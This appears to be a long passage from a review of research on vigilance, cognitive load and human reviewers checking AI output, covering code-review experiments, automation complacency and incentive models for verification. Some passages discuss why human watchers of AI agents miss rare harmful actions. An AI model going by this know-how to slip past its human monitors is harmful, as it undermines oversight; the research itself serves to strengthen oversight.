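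Many psychologists attribute the decrement to the exhaustion of mental resources. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that watching is stressful and takes hard mental work. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the resources belong to the particular executive processes that direct and control thinking, not to a general store of willpower. The rival explanation is that monotony makes people withdraw attention, so they do the task mindlessly and start thinking about something else.

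Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the two explanations against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They asked 64 students to act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a "part" appeared for a fifth of a second as a large dot between two small ones. In good parts, the small dots were equally far from the centre. One part in 20 was faulty, with one of the small dots half a centimetre further out.

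Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a faulty one, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people act mindlessly. If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, the second group should have reported a lower workload and less stress.

Both groups rated their workload near the upper end of the NASA-TLX scale, with almost identical scores, and they did not differ on distress, worry or engagement. Detection fell in both groups, but it fell more in the group with the ordinary task. If mindless routine caused the decline, one would expect detection to fall more in the other group.

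The experiment is less decisive than it looks. Only 16 students in each group rated their workload, and only once, after the watch. The card-sorting comparison task lasted four minutes, so the watchers' higher distress might reflect their 50 minutes in a soundproof room. The watchers also reported lower engagement than the card sorters, which fits the boredom explanation. In the second group, not pressing the key counted as finding a fault, so someone who stopped pressing it altogether would have had a perfect detection rate. That group raised false alarms on about 16 per cent of the good parts, compared with 3 per cent in the other group, so lapses may well have inflated its detection score.

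The high workload ratings are also ambiguous, because the students may have worked hard at judging the dots or at staying awake and on task. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, quotes Warm and two colleagues as concluding that "under load is a myth", because vigilance tasks are draining and frustrating. But people can find a task frustrating because it gives them so little to do.

Harder tasks should produce steeper declines if depletion is the cause, and easier tasks should if boredom is. Researchers have found both patterns, and sometimes neither. In the early 1960s, Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and the decline was much larger and began with the first signals. Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. In a 1977 FAA experiment, 48 men watched a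 simulated air traffic display for two hours. Performance deteriorated in the group with 16 aircraft on the screen, but not in the groups with 4 or 8. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people with the heavier load were less sensitive overall, but their sensitivity didn't fall significantly faster. Their sensitivity also remained below its starting level after a break, unlike the performance of Mackworth's rested participants.

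Some researchers have tried to reconcile the findings by proposing that people perform best under intermediate load and worse when load is too low or too high. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which detection declined under low and high load but not under intermediate load, though they add that another study did not reproduce this result. Even if the pattern is real, it has little practical use until someone can predict how much load is intermediate for a given person.

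In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a stronger version of the underload explanation, in which attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little, so that a person can't cope when demand suddenly rises. Their evidence came from a driving simulator in which automation took over some of the driving. Drivers worked on a second task when they had time to spare. As automation increased, they gave fewer correct answers for each second they spent looking at that task. Young and Stanton took this to mean that the drivers' attentional capacity had shrunk. An obvious alternative explanation is that drivers with more spare time hurried less.

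In a third group of explanations, people's capacity stays constant, but they direct it elsewhere. According to the resource-control account, which Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, the mind drifts toward its own thoughts by default, and people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task. In Robert Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost model, people continually compare the value of carrying on with that of doing something else, often without being aware of it. When nothing happens during a watch, carrying on soon seems less valuable than the alternatives.

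Mackworth's telephone call favours these accounts over simple depletion, because a call doesn't give a tired brain much rest. In 1958, H. M. Jenkins similarly found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rewards can also raise performance, though only briefly. Depletion could still explain these results if people hold something in reserve. One proposal is that the brain keeps a small store of glycogen, a form of sugar, and draws on it when the task seems worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues find this interesting but say it needs much more evidence. The proposal also makes depletion more like the theory it was competing with, since the person now decides when to use the reserve.

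### What load theory can and can't explain

The resource-depletion account is the easiest to combine with load theory. It resembles the proposal that complex learning depletes working memory, and Parasuraman's results with tones suggest that holding a standard in memory makes the decline worse. Expertise seems to help, as load theory would predict. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider in which people practised some detection tasks for hundreds of trials, until they could do them almost without effort. Their performance on those tasks stayed steady throughout the watch, while their performance on tasks that still needed deliberate effort declined as usual.

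But adding a memory task to a watching task doesn't reliably make the decline worse. In one experiment it did so when both tasks used the same sense, such as sight, and in another it had no effect even then. The theory also fits the original clock test poorly. The test involves comparing each step with the usual one, and that comparison is no more complicated after an hour than at the start. If performance depends on load and a fixed capacity, it should be good and stay good when load is low and constant.

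Underload contradicts cognitive load theory more directly, because the theory has no minimum load below which performance suffers. The theory does allow that extra load can help learning, as it did with the varied geometry problems, but only because students had to think about more of what they were supposed to learn. Young and Stanton also propose that lowering demand lowers a person's capacity to meet it, which conflicts with the theory's treatment of capacity. If they are right, a simpler log could leave the overnight watcher less prepared for the one action that matters.

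The accounts in which people shift their effort are compatible with a fixed working memory, but they concern whether people choose to use that memory, which load theory leaves out. If these accounts are right, we could not predict whether the watcher will read a log entry from the number of elements it contains.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures of everyday objects for tools. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed about 30 per cent and gave up searching sooner. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect depends on how common the targets are and doesn't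 require a long watch.

In an earlier experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. Both hits and false alarms increased as larger discs became more common, which means people reported a larger disc more readily.

The criterion can do a lot of damage by itself. With sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c*, the hit and false-alarm rates are

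$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad FA = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2. With a criterion of 0, the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent. If the criterion rises to 1, hits fall to Φ(0), or 50 per cent, and false alarms to Φ(−2), or 2 per cent. The reviewer now misses half the faults instead of about one in six. The outputs haven't changed, the load on working memory hasn't changed, and the reviewer can tell a fault from a sound output as well as before.

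When faults are rare, this shift looks like an improvement. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions overnight, 10 of them harmful, and its watcher might have a sensitivity of 2.

| Criterion | Harmful actions caught (of 10) | Harmless actions queried (of 990) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 157 | 159 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 23 | 28 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The last row shows a watcher who minimises the number of mistakes, however serious each one is. With 99 harmless actions for each harmful one, the best threshold β\* is 99. In this model, β\* equals *e* raised to the power *d′c*, so the criterion is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. He then catches one harmful action in ten and is right about 99 per cent of the time, as he would be if he never objected to anything. An organisation that rewards its watchers for overall accuracy, or complains about every false alarm, pushes them toward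 this criterion.

Watchers may become less willing to report signals even without such pressure. Several researchers have suggested that people estimate how common signals are and adjust how often they respond to match. Practice sessions usually contain many signals, so people begin by expecting too many. A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people report too many signals at first and then fall back toward the true rate, which could account for much of the decline in detection. Gawron also describes a vicious circle in which a strict watcher reports few signals, concludes that they are even rarer than he thought, and so becomes stricter and misses more.

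Feedback could help people stay vigilant, because it tells them about the signals they missed. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, participants did an 18-minute task either with or without regular reports on their performance. The standardised fall in sensitivity was 1.09 without the reports and 0.40 with them. People who got the reports also maintained their hit rate, and their criterion for reporting a signal tightened less.

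An organisation that uses AI could provide similar feedback by planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed. It would have to choose how many to plant. Frequent planted errors would keep reviewers alert, but would also lead them to expect more faults than the system produces and to waste time on false alarms. Gawron makes the related objection that false signals on military and aviation displays can mislead operators about the state of the system.

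A reviewer who misses rare faults because he stops searching early needs to spend longer on each output. Reading more slowly would help very little if his criterion has only tightened, because he may have read every line as carefully as before.

### Systems that are usually right

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. The AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, applies the idea to clinicians who now review AI output instead of making diagnoses or drafting messages themselves. It warns that they may monitor a reliable tool less closely over time and miss its few errors. The agency calls this a vigilance decrement, but complacency and vigilance decrements arise in different conditions.

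In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring for people's attention. Parasuraman had demonstrated this in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In their flight simulation, participants kept an aircraft on course and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engine gauges. Participants missed more of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, missed signals even when they had nothing else to do.

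Load theory can explain part of this, since the other tasks use working memory that the person would need for checking. It doesn't explain why a system's track record matters. In the simulation, people with the consistently reliable system and people with the variable one had the same competing tasks but used their available capacity differently. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it, although skill should protect people if load were the whole problem.

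It is also hard to say when reduced monitoring is a mistake. Suppose the developer is writing her own code while an agent works on something else. If the agent has made one small error in its last 500 changes, she is probably right to spend more time on her own code, unless the next error could delete the customer table. To diagnose complacency from a missed fault, one must consider how often she should have looked, given the agent's record and the harm an error could do. Complacency in this setting also needs a different remedy than boredom does. The developer may need fewer competing tasks while she reviews, whereas her colleague on the night watch may need more to do.

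### How far these experiments resemble reading an AI's output

Detection does decline over time outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at noticing critical events the longer they supervised the car, even in realistic conditions, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring with similar results. But specialists examining mammograms for signs of cancer showed no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters more than missing a misplaced dot. Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that experimenters largely create the decline by imposing a long, pointless watch on people who would never choose it.

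A long report or code change should be easier to check than the signals in a laboratory watch, for several reasons. In the experiment by Grier and colleagues, the dots vanished after a fifth of a second and the next part arrived whether or not the student was ready. A reviewer can stop and reread a paragraph, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that people perform better when they control the pace. Text also varies more than dots do. Teichner restricted his analysis to simple signals, partly because more complex tasks seemed less prone to a decline, so his 35 minutes can't serve as a limit on how long someone should review code.

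In other respects the reviewer has the harder job. The students had eight minutes of practice with feedback, and Grier and colleagues kept only those who detected at least 75 per cent of the signals. Students who missed a signal in the main watch had therefore shown that they could usually detect it. According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting an error depends partly on whether the overseer is able to identify it, which is often uncertain with an AI's output. The reviewer of a long report doesn't know what form a fault will take. It may be an invented figure, a missing exception or two correct statements that can't both apply. To find it, the reviewer may have to hold several elements in mind at once, as with the late flight and the taxi fare, but laboratory watches almost never require this.

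Shalev compares vigilance to checking spelling, which is easy in one sentence and harder in a long text. The comparison works for faults a reader can recognise on sight. It works less well for a wrong conclusion on page nine of an AI's report, which looks correct until the reader connects it with something on page two.

Watching an agent's log is closer to Mackworth's clock, but a log usually keeps its earlier entries, so the watcher can catch up after a lapse if the harm isn't immediate. The timing can also be less regular, since an agent may do nothing for ten minutes and then run thirty commands in a few seconds. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect fewer signals when events arrive at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between events without the risk of missing one. Faults may also be much rarer than in the laboratory, where signals usually make up 2 to 5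 per cent of events. If one action in several thousand is harmful, the watcher could go for weeks without seeing a real fault, and his record wouldn't show whether he could still catch one.

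## Experiments and transcripts that measure load during review

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any, and researchers have studied that work with planted errors, memory tests and load questionnaires. These studies are the closest test of whether cognitive load theory applies to reviewing as well as learning.

### Faults that span several passages

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to an unfamiliar text editor. The first change showed 31 lines and contained three faults. The other two showed 490 lines with nine faults and 233 lines with ten faults, most of which the researchers had planted. Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing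 arithmetic.

Six of the 22 faults required a reviewer to combine information from several passages, or were at least much easier to find that way. In the small change, for example, one passage moved a column in a list of files. It took the column's old position first and its new position second, but another passage supplied them in the opposite order. Each passage looks fine alone. In load theory's terms, this fault has higher element interactivity than a misspelled message, which a reviewer can spot in a single line.

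A larger working memory should therefore help with faults that span several passages and make little difference to the others, and Baum and colleagues found this pattern. The table shows how strongly each of four measures was related to the number of faults a developer found, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that developers rank in the same order on the measure and on faults found.

| | Faults spanning several passages | Faults within one passage |
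|---|---|---|
| Working memory score | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| How often the developer reviews code | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Height of the developer's screen | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The relation with working memory was modest. A high score seemed necessary for finding many of the harder faults, but did not guarantee finding them. Time spent reviewing had the strongest relation with both kinds of fault. When Baum and colleagues built a statistical model of all the faults found, time was the only factor strong enough to include, and each additional fault was associated with about 15 more minutes of reviewing. Finding faults may itself have added some of that time, since a developer who spots one has to stop and describe it.

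Load theory also predicts that experience helps most when a fault involves many elements. The figures for reviewing practice fit this prediction, but years of professional experience were related almost equally to finding both kinds of fault. The results for screen height don't fit well either. A taller screen shows more code at once, which should help mainly when a reviewer has to compare distant passages, but developers with taller screens found more faults of both kinds. Many of them belonged to a company team that took part in a quiet room and did better in general, so they may have had other advantages.

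### Why reviewers miss more in large changes

Developers found 59 per cent of the faults in the small change and 35 per cent in the large ones. Since some faults are easier to spot than others, Baum and colleagues also compared faults of a single type, in which the code supplies two values in the wrong order. The small change contained one of these faults, and 38 of the 50 developers found it. The 490-line change contained two; 19 developers found one and 16 found the other.

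According to load theory, the large change overloaded developers' working memory. If so, the increase in size should have hurt developers with low memory scores most, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that it did. They could not tell whether the developers were overloaded or had put in too little effort.

The review times suggest that effort played a part. Developers spent an average of about 16 seconds per displayed line on the small change and 3 seconds per line on the 490-line change. These figures exaggerate the difference in care, because developers were still getting used to the task during the small review, and much of the large change was code that had only moved. Even so, developers may have decided how long to spend on the whole review and spread that time over more lines, rather than run out of working memory.

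The effects of tiring look more like skimming than depleted working memory. Developers spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 minutes on their second, and the average number of faults they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The whole decline was in faults that a reviewer could find within one passage. The average for faults that span several passages stayed at about 0.7. If working memory had been running low, developers should have started missing these harder faults first, though they found so few of them that a decline would have been difficult to detect. The averages also leave out 13 people who gave up during the second large review.

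### The order of passages and files

The split-attention effect implies that reviewers should do better when related passages are next to each other. Baum and colleagues tested this by arranging the large changes in good and bad orders. A good order kept related passages together, such as a piece of code and the code that uses it, and a bad order scattered them.

For 18 developers, both the good and the bad order kept each file's passages together, as ordinary review tools do. These developers found a median of 8.7 faults an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. Among the 11 of them with lower memory scores, the difference was larger, 10.1 against 5.3. Both differences are in the direction load theory predicts, but neither was statistically significant. In another group, where the orders could split files up, the median was better with the good order but the mean was better with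 the bad one. The experiment was too small to be conclusive, because Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 people, but they got 50 and divided them among three comparisons.

The developers seemed to notice the difference in order. When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 chose the one in the worse order, 13 chose the other, and 11 saw no difference. An experimenter relying on these ratings would have been more confident in the benefit of good ordering than the number of faults found justified.

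In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied the order of whole files, which popular review tools list alphabetically. They examined 219,476 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project's code) and found that files nearer the top of the list received more comments. They then gave 106 developers a change of five short files, with one fault in the first file and a different fault in the last. They swapped the two faulty files for some developers, chosen at random.

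One of the faults was in a rule for customer discounts. According to a comment in the code, customers from membership level 2 upwards should get a discount, but the rule left out level 2. Developers had 64 per cent lower odds of finding this fault when its file came last than when it came first. If half of them would have found it with the file first, about a quarter would have found it with the file last. The other fault was a missing instruction to stop, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for orders to the UK. The position of its file made no difference to the odds of finding it.

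Load theory could explain why only one fault was affected, but a simple decline in attention would explain it at least as well. To find the error in the discount rule, a developer has to compare several membership levels in the comment with the conditions in the code, whereas many programmers might recognise the missing stop on sight because it is a common mistake. But the load explanation came after the result, a habit de Jong criticised in research on learning. Fregnan and colleagues also made sure the two faulty files were unconnected, so nobody needed to remember the first file to check the last. Developers spent less time looking at the last file, which is consistent with a decline in attention.

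Position seems to have a much smaller effect on the bugs that end up in real software. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that 56.7 per cent of files at the top of the list were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of files in thirtieth place. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the size of the change may account for some of this difference.

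Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any particular file would receive a comment by 8.7 per cent, so nine more files would cut those odds by more than half. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right, so this doesn't show that commenting is useless, but a team can't judge how well it has reviewed a file by counting the comments.

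Changes of about ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, and both very small and very large changes had higher rates. A simple version of load theory would predict that the smallest changes are safest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context to judge them.

### Checklists meant to reduce load

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested whether checklists reduce reviewers' load. They analysed reviews by 67 developers from an outsourcing company in India, using the same three code changes as Baum and colleagues. One group reviewed the code without help, another had an 18-item checklist, and a third had a guided version of that checklist. The guided version highlighted one piece of code at a time, showed only the items relevant to it, and made the developer mark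 each item before moving on. After each review, the developers rated how demanding the task was and how much effort they had put in.

The guided checklist used the most techniques for reducing load, but it did not work best, even on the large changes, where it should have had the greatest advantage. Developers who used it seemed to find more faults in the small change, but this advantage disappeared once Gonçalves and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as stress and review time. It also had no reliable effect on rated load, and people who used it took about half an hour longer to finish the experiment. The ordinary checklist did better on the most complex change, where developers who used it reported less load and found faults faster than those without help.

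Developers who reported a higher load found more faults in the small change. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because half of the questions were about effort rather than the demands of the task. A developer who works hard at a review will report more effort and may well find more faults. Gonçalves and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

The developers found only 12.5 per cent of the faults in the small change, 7.5 per cent in one large change and 2.4 per cent (about a quarter of a fault per person) in the other, so none of these results is very reliable. Most did not regularly review code, and they answered many of the questions about the code wrongly. A checklist item such as "check the boundary conditions" is little help to someone who doesn't understand what the code is supposed to do.

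### Students reading code with an AI

The developers in these experiments reviewed code without AI. White and colleagues measured the effect of AI access on load. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, between about 30 and 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could question Gemini, Google's AI model, on a second screen. They then lost access to the AI and answered four questions about the code, which remained visible. Throughout both stages, they did the detection-response task, pressing a button at each vibration.

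| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, whole task | 11.2% slower | – |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower | – |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower | – |
| Vibrations answered | 93% | 97% |
| Average quiz score (out of 4) | 3.22 | 3.23 |

The students' ratings of workload and difficulty did not reliably differ between the two conditions.

Each student worked both with and without AI, and White and colleagues varied the order and which pieces of code came with AI, so access to the AI is the most likely cause of the slower reactions. But the experiment can't show what kind of load was responsible. The students had to split their attention between two screens, and someone with an AI built into their code editor might avoid much of that extraneous load. Some students also compared the AI's explanation with their own reading of the code, as a careful reviewer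 should. Either activity could have slowed their reactions.

Roughly a quarter of the students largely relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code. One wrote that they "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." These students should have slowed down least if checking the explanations slowed reactions, but they might have slowed down most if the cause was having to read long explanations.

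White and colleagues did not plant errors in the code or in the AI's explanations, so the experiment can't show whether students with AI would have caught more or fewer faults. The quiz measured understanding, and about half of the attempts earned full marks, which left little room for AI to improve the scores. The students also didn't have to decide whether to accept something the AI had written, as a reviewer would.

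The slower reactions during the quiz are harder to explain, because the AI was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used it understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. Students who had skimmed the code may have been reading it closely for the first time. If so, using AI postponed some of the work of understanding the code, and a reviewer who approved a change after reading only the explanation would never do that work.

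More experienced students slowed down about as much as the others, although under load theory, knowing Java should make both the code and the explanation easier to follow. White and colleagues infer that the burden came from using the tool rather than from the code. But only one of the 20 students had less than a year's experience with Java, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between beginners and everyone else.

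### Felt load and measured load

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice how much effort using the AI took. This is plausible, since a fluent explanation can make a task feel easier even while the reader works to compare it with the code. But the unchanged ratings could also easily have hidden a small difference in how demanding the reading felt. The reaction-time analysis used 8,048 responses, while six tasks for 20 students would give only 120 ratings on each questionnaire. The students also filled in the questionnaires after the quiz, so their ratings covered several minutes without AI as well as the time spent using it.

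People's impressions are sometimes more accurate. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025) found that developers' ratings of their workload generally agreed with records of their behaviour. During everyday work, the developers felt that AI made them more productive but also increased their cognitive load.

Lower load ratings are ambiguous too. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes coding assistants that use tests to establish what a person wants the code to do. People who judged AI-written code with these assistants reported less load, perhaps because they had fewer suggestions to evaluate and a test gave them something concrete to reason about. They may also have checked less, which is a possible explanation for any low rating.

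In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Guangrui Fan and colleagues tried to measure the burden of checking from what programmers do. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, on a website of paper summaries, the experiment had 60 participants and three Python programming tasks. It compared working without AI to using the same AI model through suggestions inside the code, a chat, or structured prompts. Fan and colleagues combined signs of checking and repair into an index of "verification load": failures, the time before a programmer first compiled the code, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

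With AI, people had a lower workload, finished sooner and wrote more correct programs, though results differed somewhat between the three ways of using it. But stress and fatigue increased over the tasks, and the index statistically accounted for part of that increase. The CHI 2026 map gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how tiring the checking was or how much of the benefit it cancelled.

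The index would also be a poor measure of reviewer attention. A programmer who pauses may be examining the code carefully or may be lost. One who accepts the first suggestion without testing it would rarely pause, rewrite little and perhaps have no visible failures, so she could score low on verification load without verifying anything. The index is better suited to finding which designs make programmers struggle. The experiment covered only a single session and a small check the next day, so it provides little evidence about someone who reviews an agent's work for months.

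### Load estimated from conversations

In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated cognitive load from the text of conversations, which avoids interrupting work with questionnaires or using the special equipment that reaction-time tasks need. They asked 34 finance professionals to value a company with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o and to write a report. Their data consisted of 1,178 observations, each covering one person's work on one part of the task.

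The method first divides the valuation into small subtasks and builds a map of related financial concepts from a collection of documents. A program then estimates how many elements of the task each message refers to and how well they fit together, both within the message and with the earlier conversation. Suppose an analyst asks which growth rate to use, and the AI answers, then adds paragraphs on tax and the company's competitors. The answer contributes to intrinsic load because the analyst needs it for the current subtask. The unrelated paragraphs make the message less coherent and raise its estimated extraneous load, even if they are accurate and useful later.

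Lepine and colleagues separately matched sentences in the conversation to sentences in the final report to estimate how much of the AI's material each person had used. In their main statistical models, using more of this material was associated with higher quality (coefficients of about 0.32 to 0.35). Extraneous load was associated with lower quality (about −0.47 to −0.49), and its coefficient was roughly three times that of intrinsic load (about −0.15). The strongest predictor of a decline was the AI switching to a different subtask unprompted. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's material, but their work also suffered more when extraneous load was high.

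These results fit load theory well. Irrelevant material did more harm than difficult material, and knowledge appeared to protect somewhat against the harm. The finding about switching indirectly supports the prediction that an off-topic question, such as the travel assistant's question about a window seat, makes a review harder.

However, Lepine and colleagues describe their estimates as proxies, and the one for intrinsic load may be less accurate than the other because a transcript shows only part of what a person already knows. If so, its coefficient is probably too small, and the threefold difference may partly reflect how accurately the program measured each kind of load.

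The study is also correlational, because Lepine and colleagues did not assign people to coherent and incoherent conversations. An analyst who doesn't understand a subtask may ask confused questions, receive confused answers and write a poor section. This is a real possibility because when a person's message had a high extraneous load, the AI's next response tended to have one too, but the study found no reliable effect in the other direction. An experiment could settle the question by making the AI change the subject at random points.

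Even a well-controlled version would measure the quality of the work rather than attention to the AI's output. A person could score highly by copying good paragraphs from the AI without reading them. If one of those paragraphs contained a planted error, that person might do much worse than a colleague who wrote a less polished report but checked every figure.

### Whether load tracks attention or accuracy

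Across these studies, load is not a reliable guide to attention or accuracy, because most measures of it combine the demands of the task with the effort the reviewer puts in. When a task demands more than reviewers can hold in mind, they miss faults, as the results for working memory suggest. Greater effort also raises load, but it is likely to help reviewers find more faults. A high score on a questionnaire could therefore come from a reviewer who is struggling with a badly arranged change or from one who is examining a well-arranged change with great care.

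Review time is a better guide to attention than load measures are, though an imperfect one. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, it had the strongest relation with finding faults. In the one by Gonçalves and colleagues, developers who spent longer on one of the large changes found more faults in it. Load measures are more useful for explaining a change in performance once someone has recorded the time, the checks and the faults found. When reviewers miss more faults, it is reasonable to suspect overload if they also spend longer and report more load, but if they spend less time and report less load, they are probably reviewing less carefully.

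None of these studies varied load while people rated an AI's outputs for safety. A study could do this by giving raters a set of chatbot answers, some of which break a rule in a written policy. Half the raters would see the relevant rule beside each answer, and the others would have to look it up on a separate page. Some raters in each half would receive a bonus for every correct decision. If the raters with the separate page missed more violations even when they had the bonus and took their time, the layout would be making the comparison too hard. If the bonus removed the difference, they were able to make the comparison but did not think it worth turning to the other page without the bonus.

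## Experiments on when people choose to check

The main alternative to explaining missed faults by limited working memory is that people choose not to check. A rater who never looks up a rule, for example, may have working memory to spare but think the rule isn't worth looking up. On this account, people weigh the time and effort of a check against its likely benefit, which depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. If the benefit seems too small, they accept the output, even if they could easily have checked it.

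### What a minute of checking is worth

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes this comparison in minutes. Suppose a fault in the agent's blank-name fix would take the developer five minutes on average to find and another ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if she missed it. At the start, each minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. If the chance that the change is faulty is *q*, the first minute of checking therefore saves *q* × 1/5 × 590, or 118*q*, minutes on average. That is more than the minute spent checking if *q* is above 1/118, or about 0.85 per cent.

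If one change in ten is faulty, the first minute of checking is worth nearly 12 minutes. Later minutes are worth less, because she will probably have found any fault already. Lijo gives the best total checking time as

$$V^* = \kappa \,\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where κ is the average time needed to find a fault, *R* is the repair time, *c* is the cost of a miss, and *q*† is the break-even chance of a fault. The table applies this formula to 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty.

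| | Checking time per change | Faults missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the true fault rate | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| She thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are | 0.8 minutes | 85 |
| She bears only 60 of the 600 minutes a miss costs | none | 100 |
| As in the first row, but faults take half as long to find | 7.9 minutes | 4.2 |

In the third row, the developer judges the risk correctly, but checking isn't worth her while because most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict between workers and their employers. In their model, a small difference in how well two rational workers can verify an output may lead one to check it and the other not to check at all.

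*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the AI improves and faults become rarer. For example, suppose a check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1 and always finds any fault. The bonus for a correct output must then exceed £10 when one output in ten is wrong, and £1,000 when one in a thousand is.

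Load theory mainly concerns how long it takes to find a fault. Putting related details side by side should shorten that time, so both accounts predict that a better layout will help, as in the last row. They make different predictions when the layout stays the same but the stakes or the expected error rate change. If people choose how much to check, they should adjust their checking in response, but if they are already at the limit of their working memory, a bonus shouldn't help them much.

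### Mazes with a one-cent or fifty-cent prize

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

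When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Some people also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall, so following it exposed the error. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in the easy ones, where people could find the exit without help. It also did not help in medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to. Writing the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

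These results fit both the choice account and load theory. Matching a list of moves to a maze requires people to split their attention between two sources, and a blue line removes nearly all of that work. The fourth experiment separates the accounts better because it changed only the reward. 114 people solved large mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was larger. The mazes were equally hard in both halves, so at least some of the overreliance at one cent came from people who could have found the error. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered each person both rewards, which may have made the smaller one seem especially poor.

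### When higher stakes fail to help

Later experiments show that rewards readily change how people use AI advice, but improve their accuracy much less. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a simple rule for someone choosing between accepting an AI's answer and working out their own:

$$\text{accept if} \quad P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

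*P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If λ is a tenth of γ + β, someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time should accept answers from an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time.

They then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned the same amount for any correct answer. A second group earned a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus for doing so, but only on pictures where the AI was unsure.

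| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

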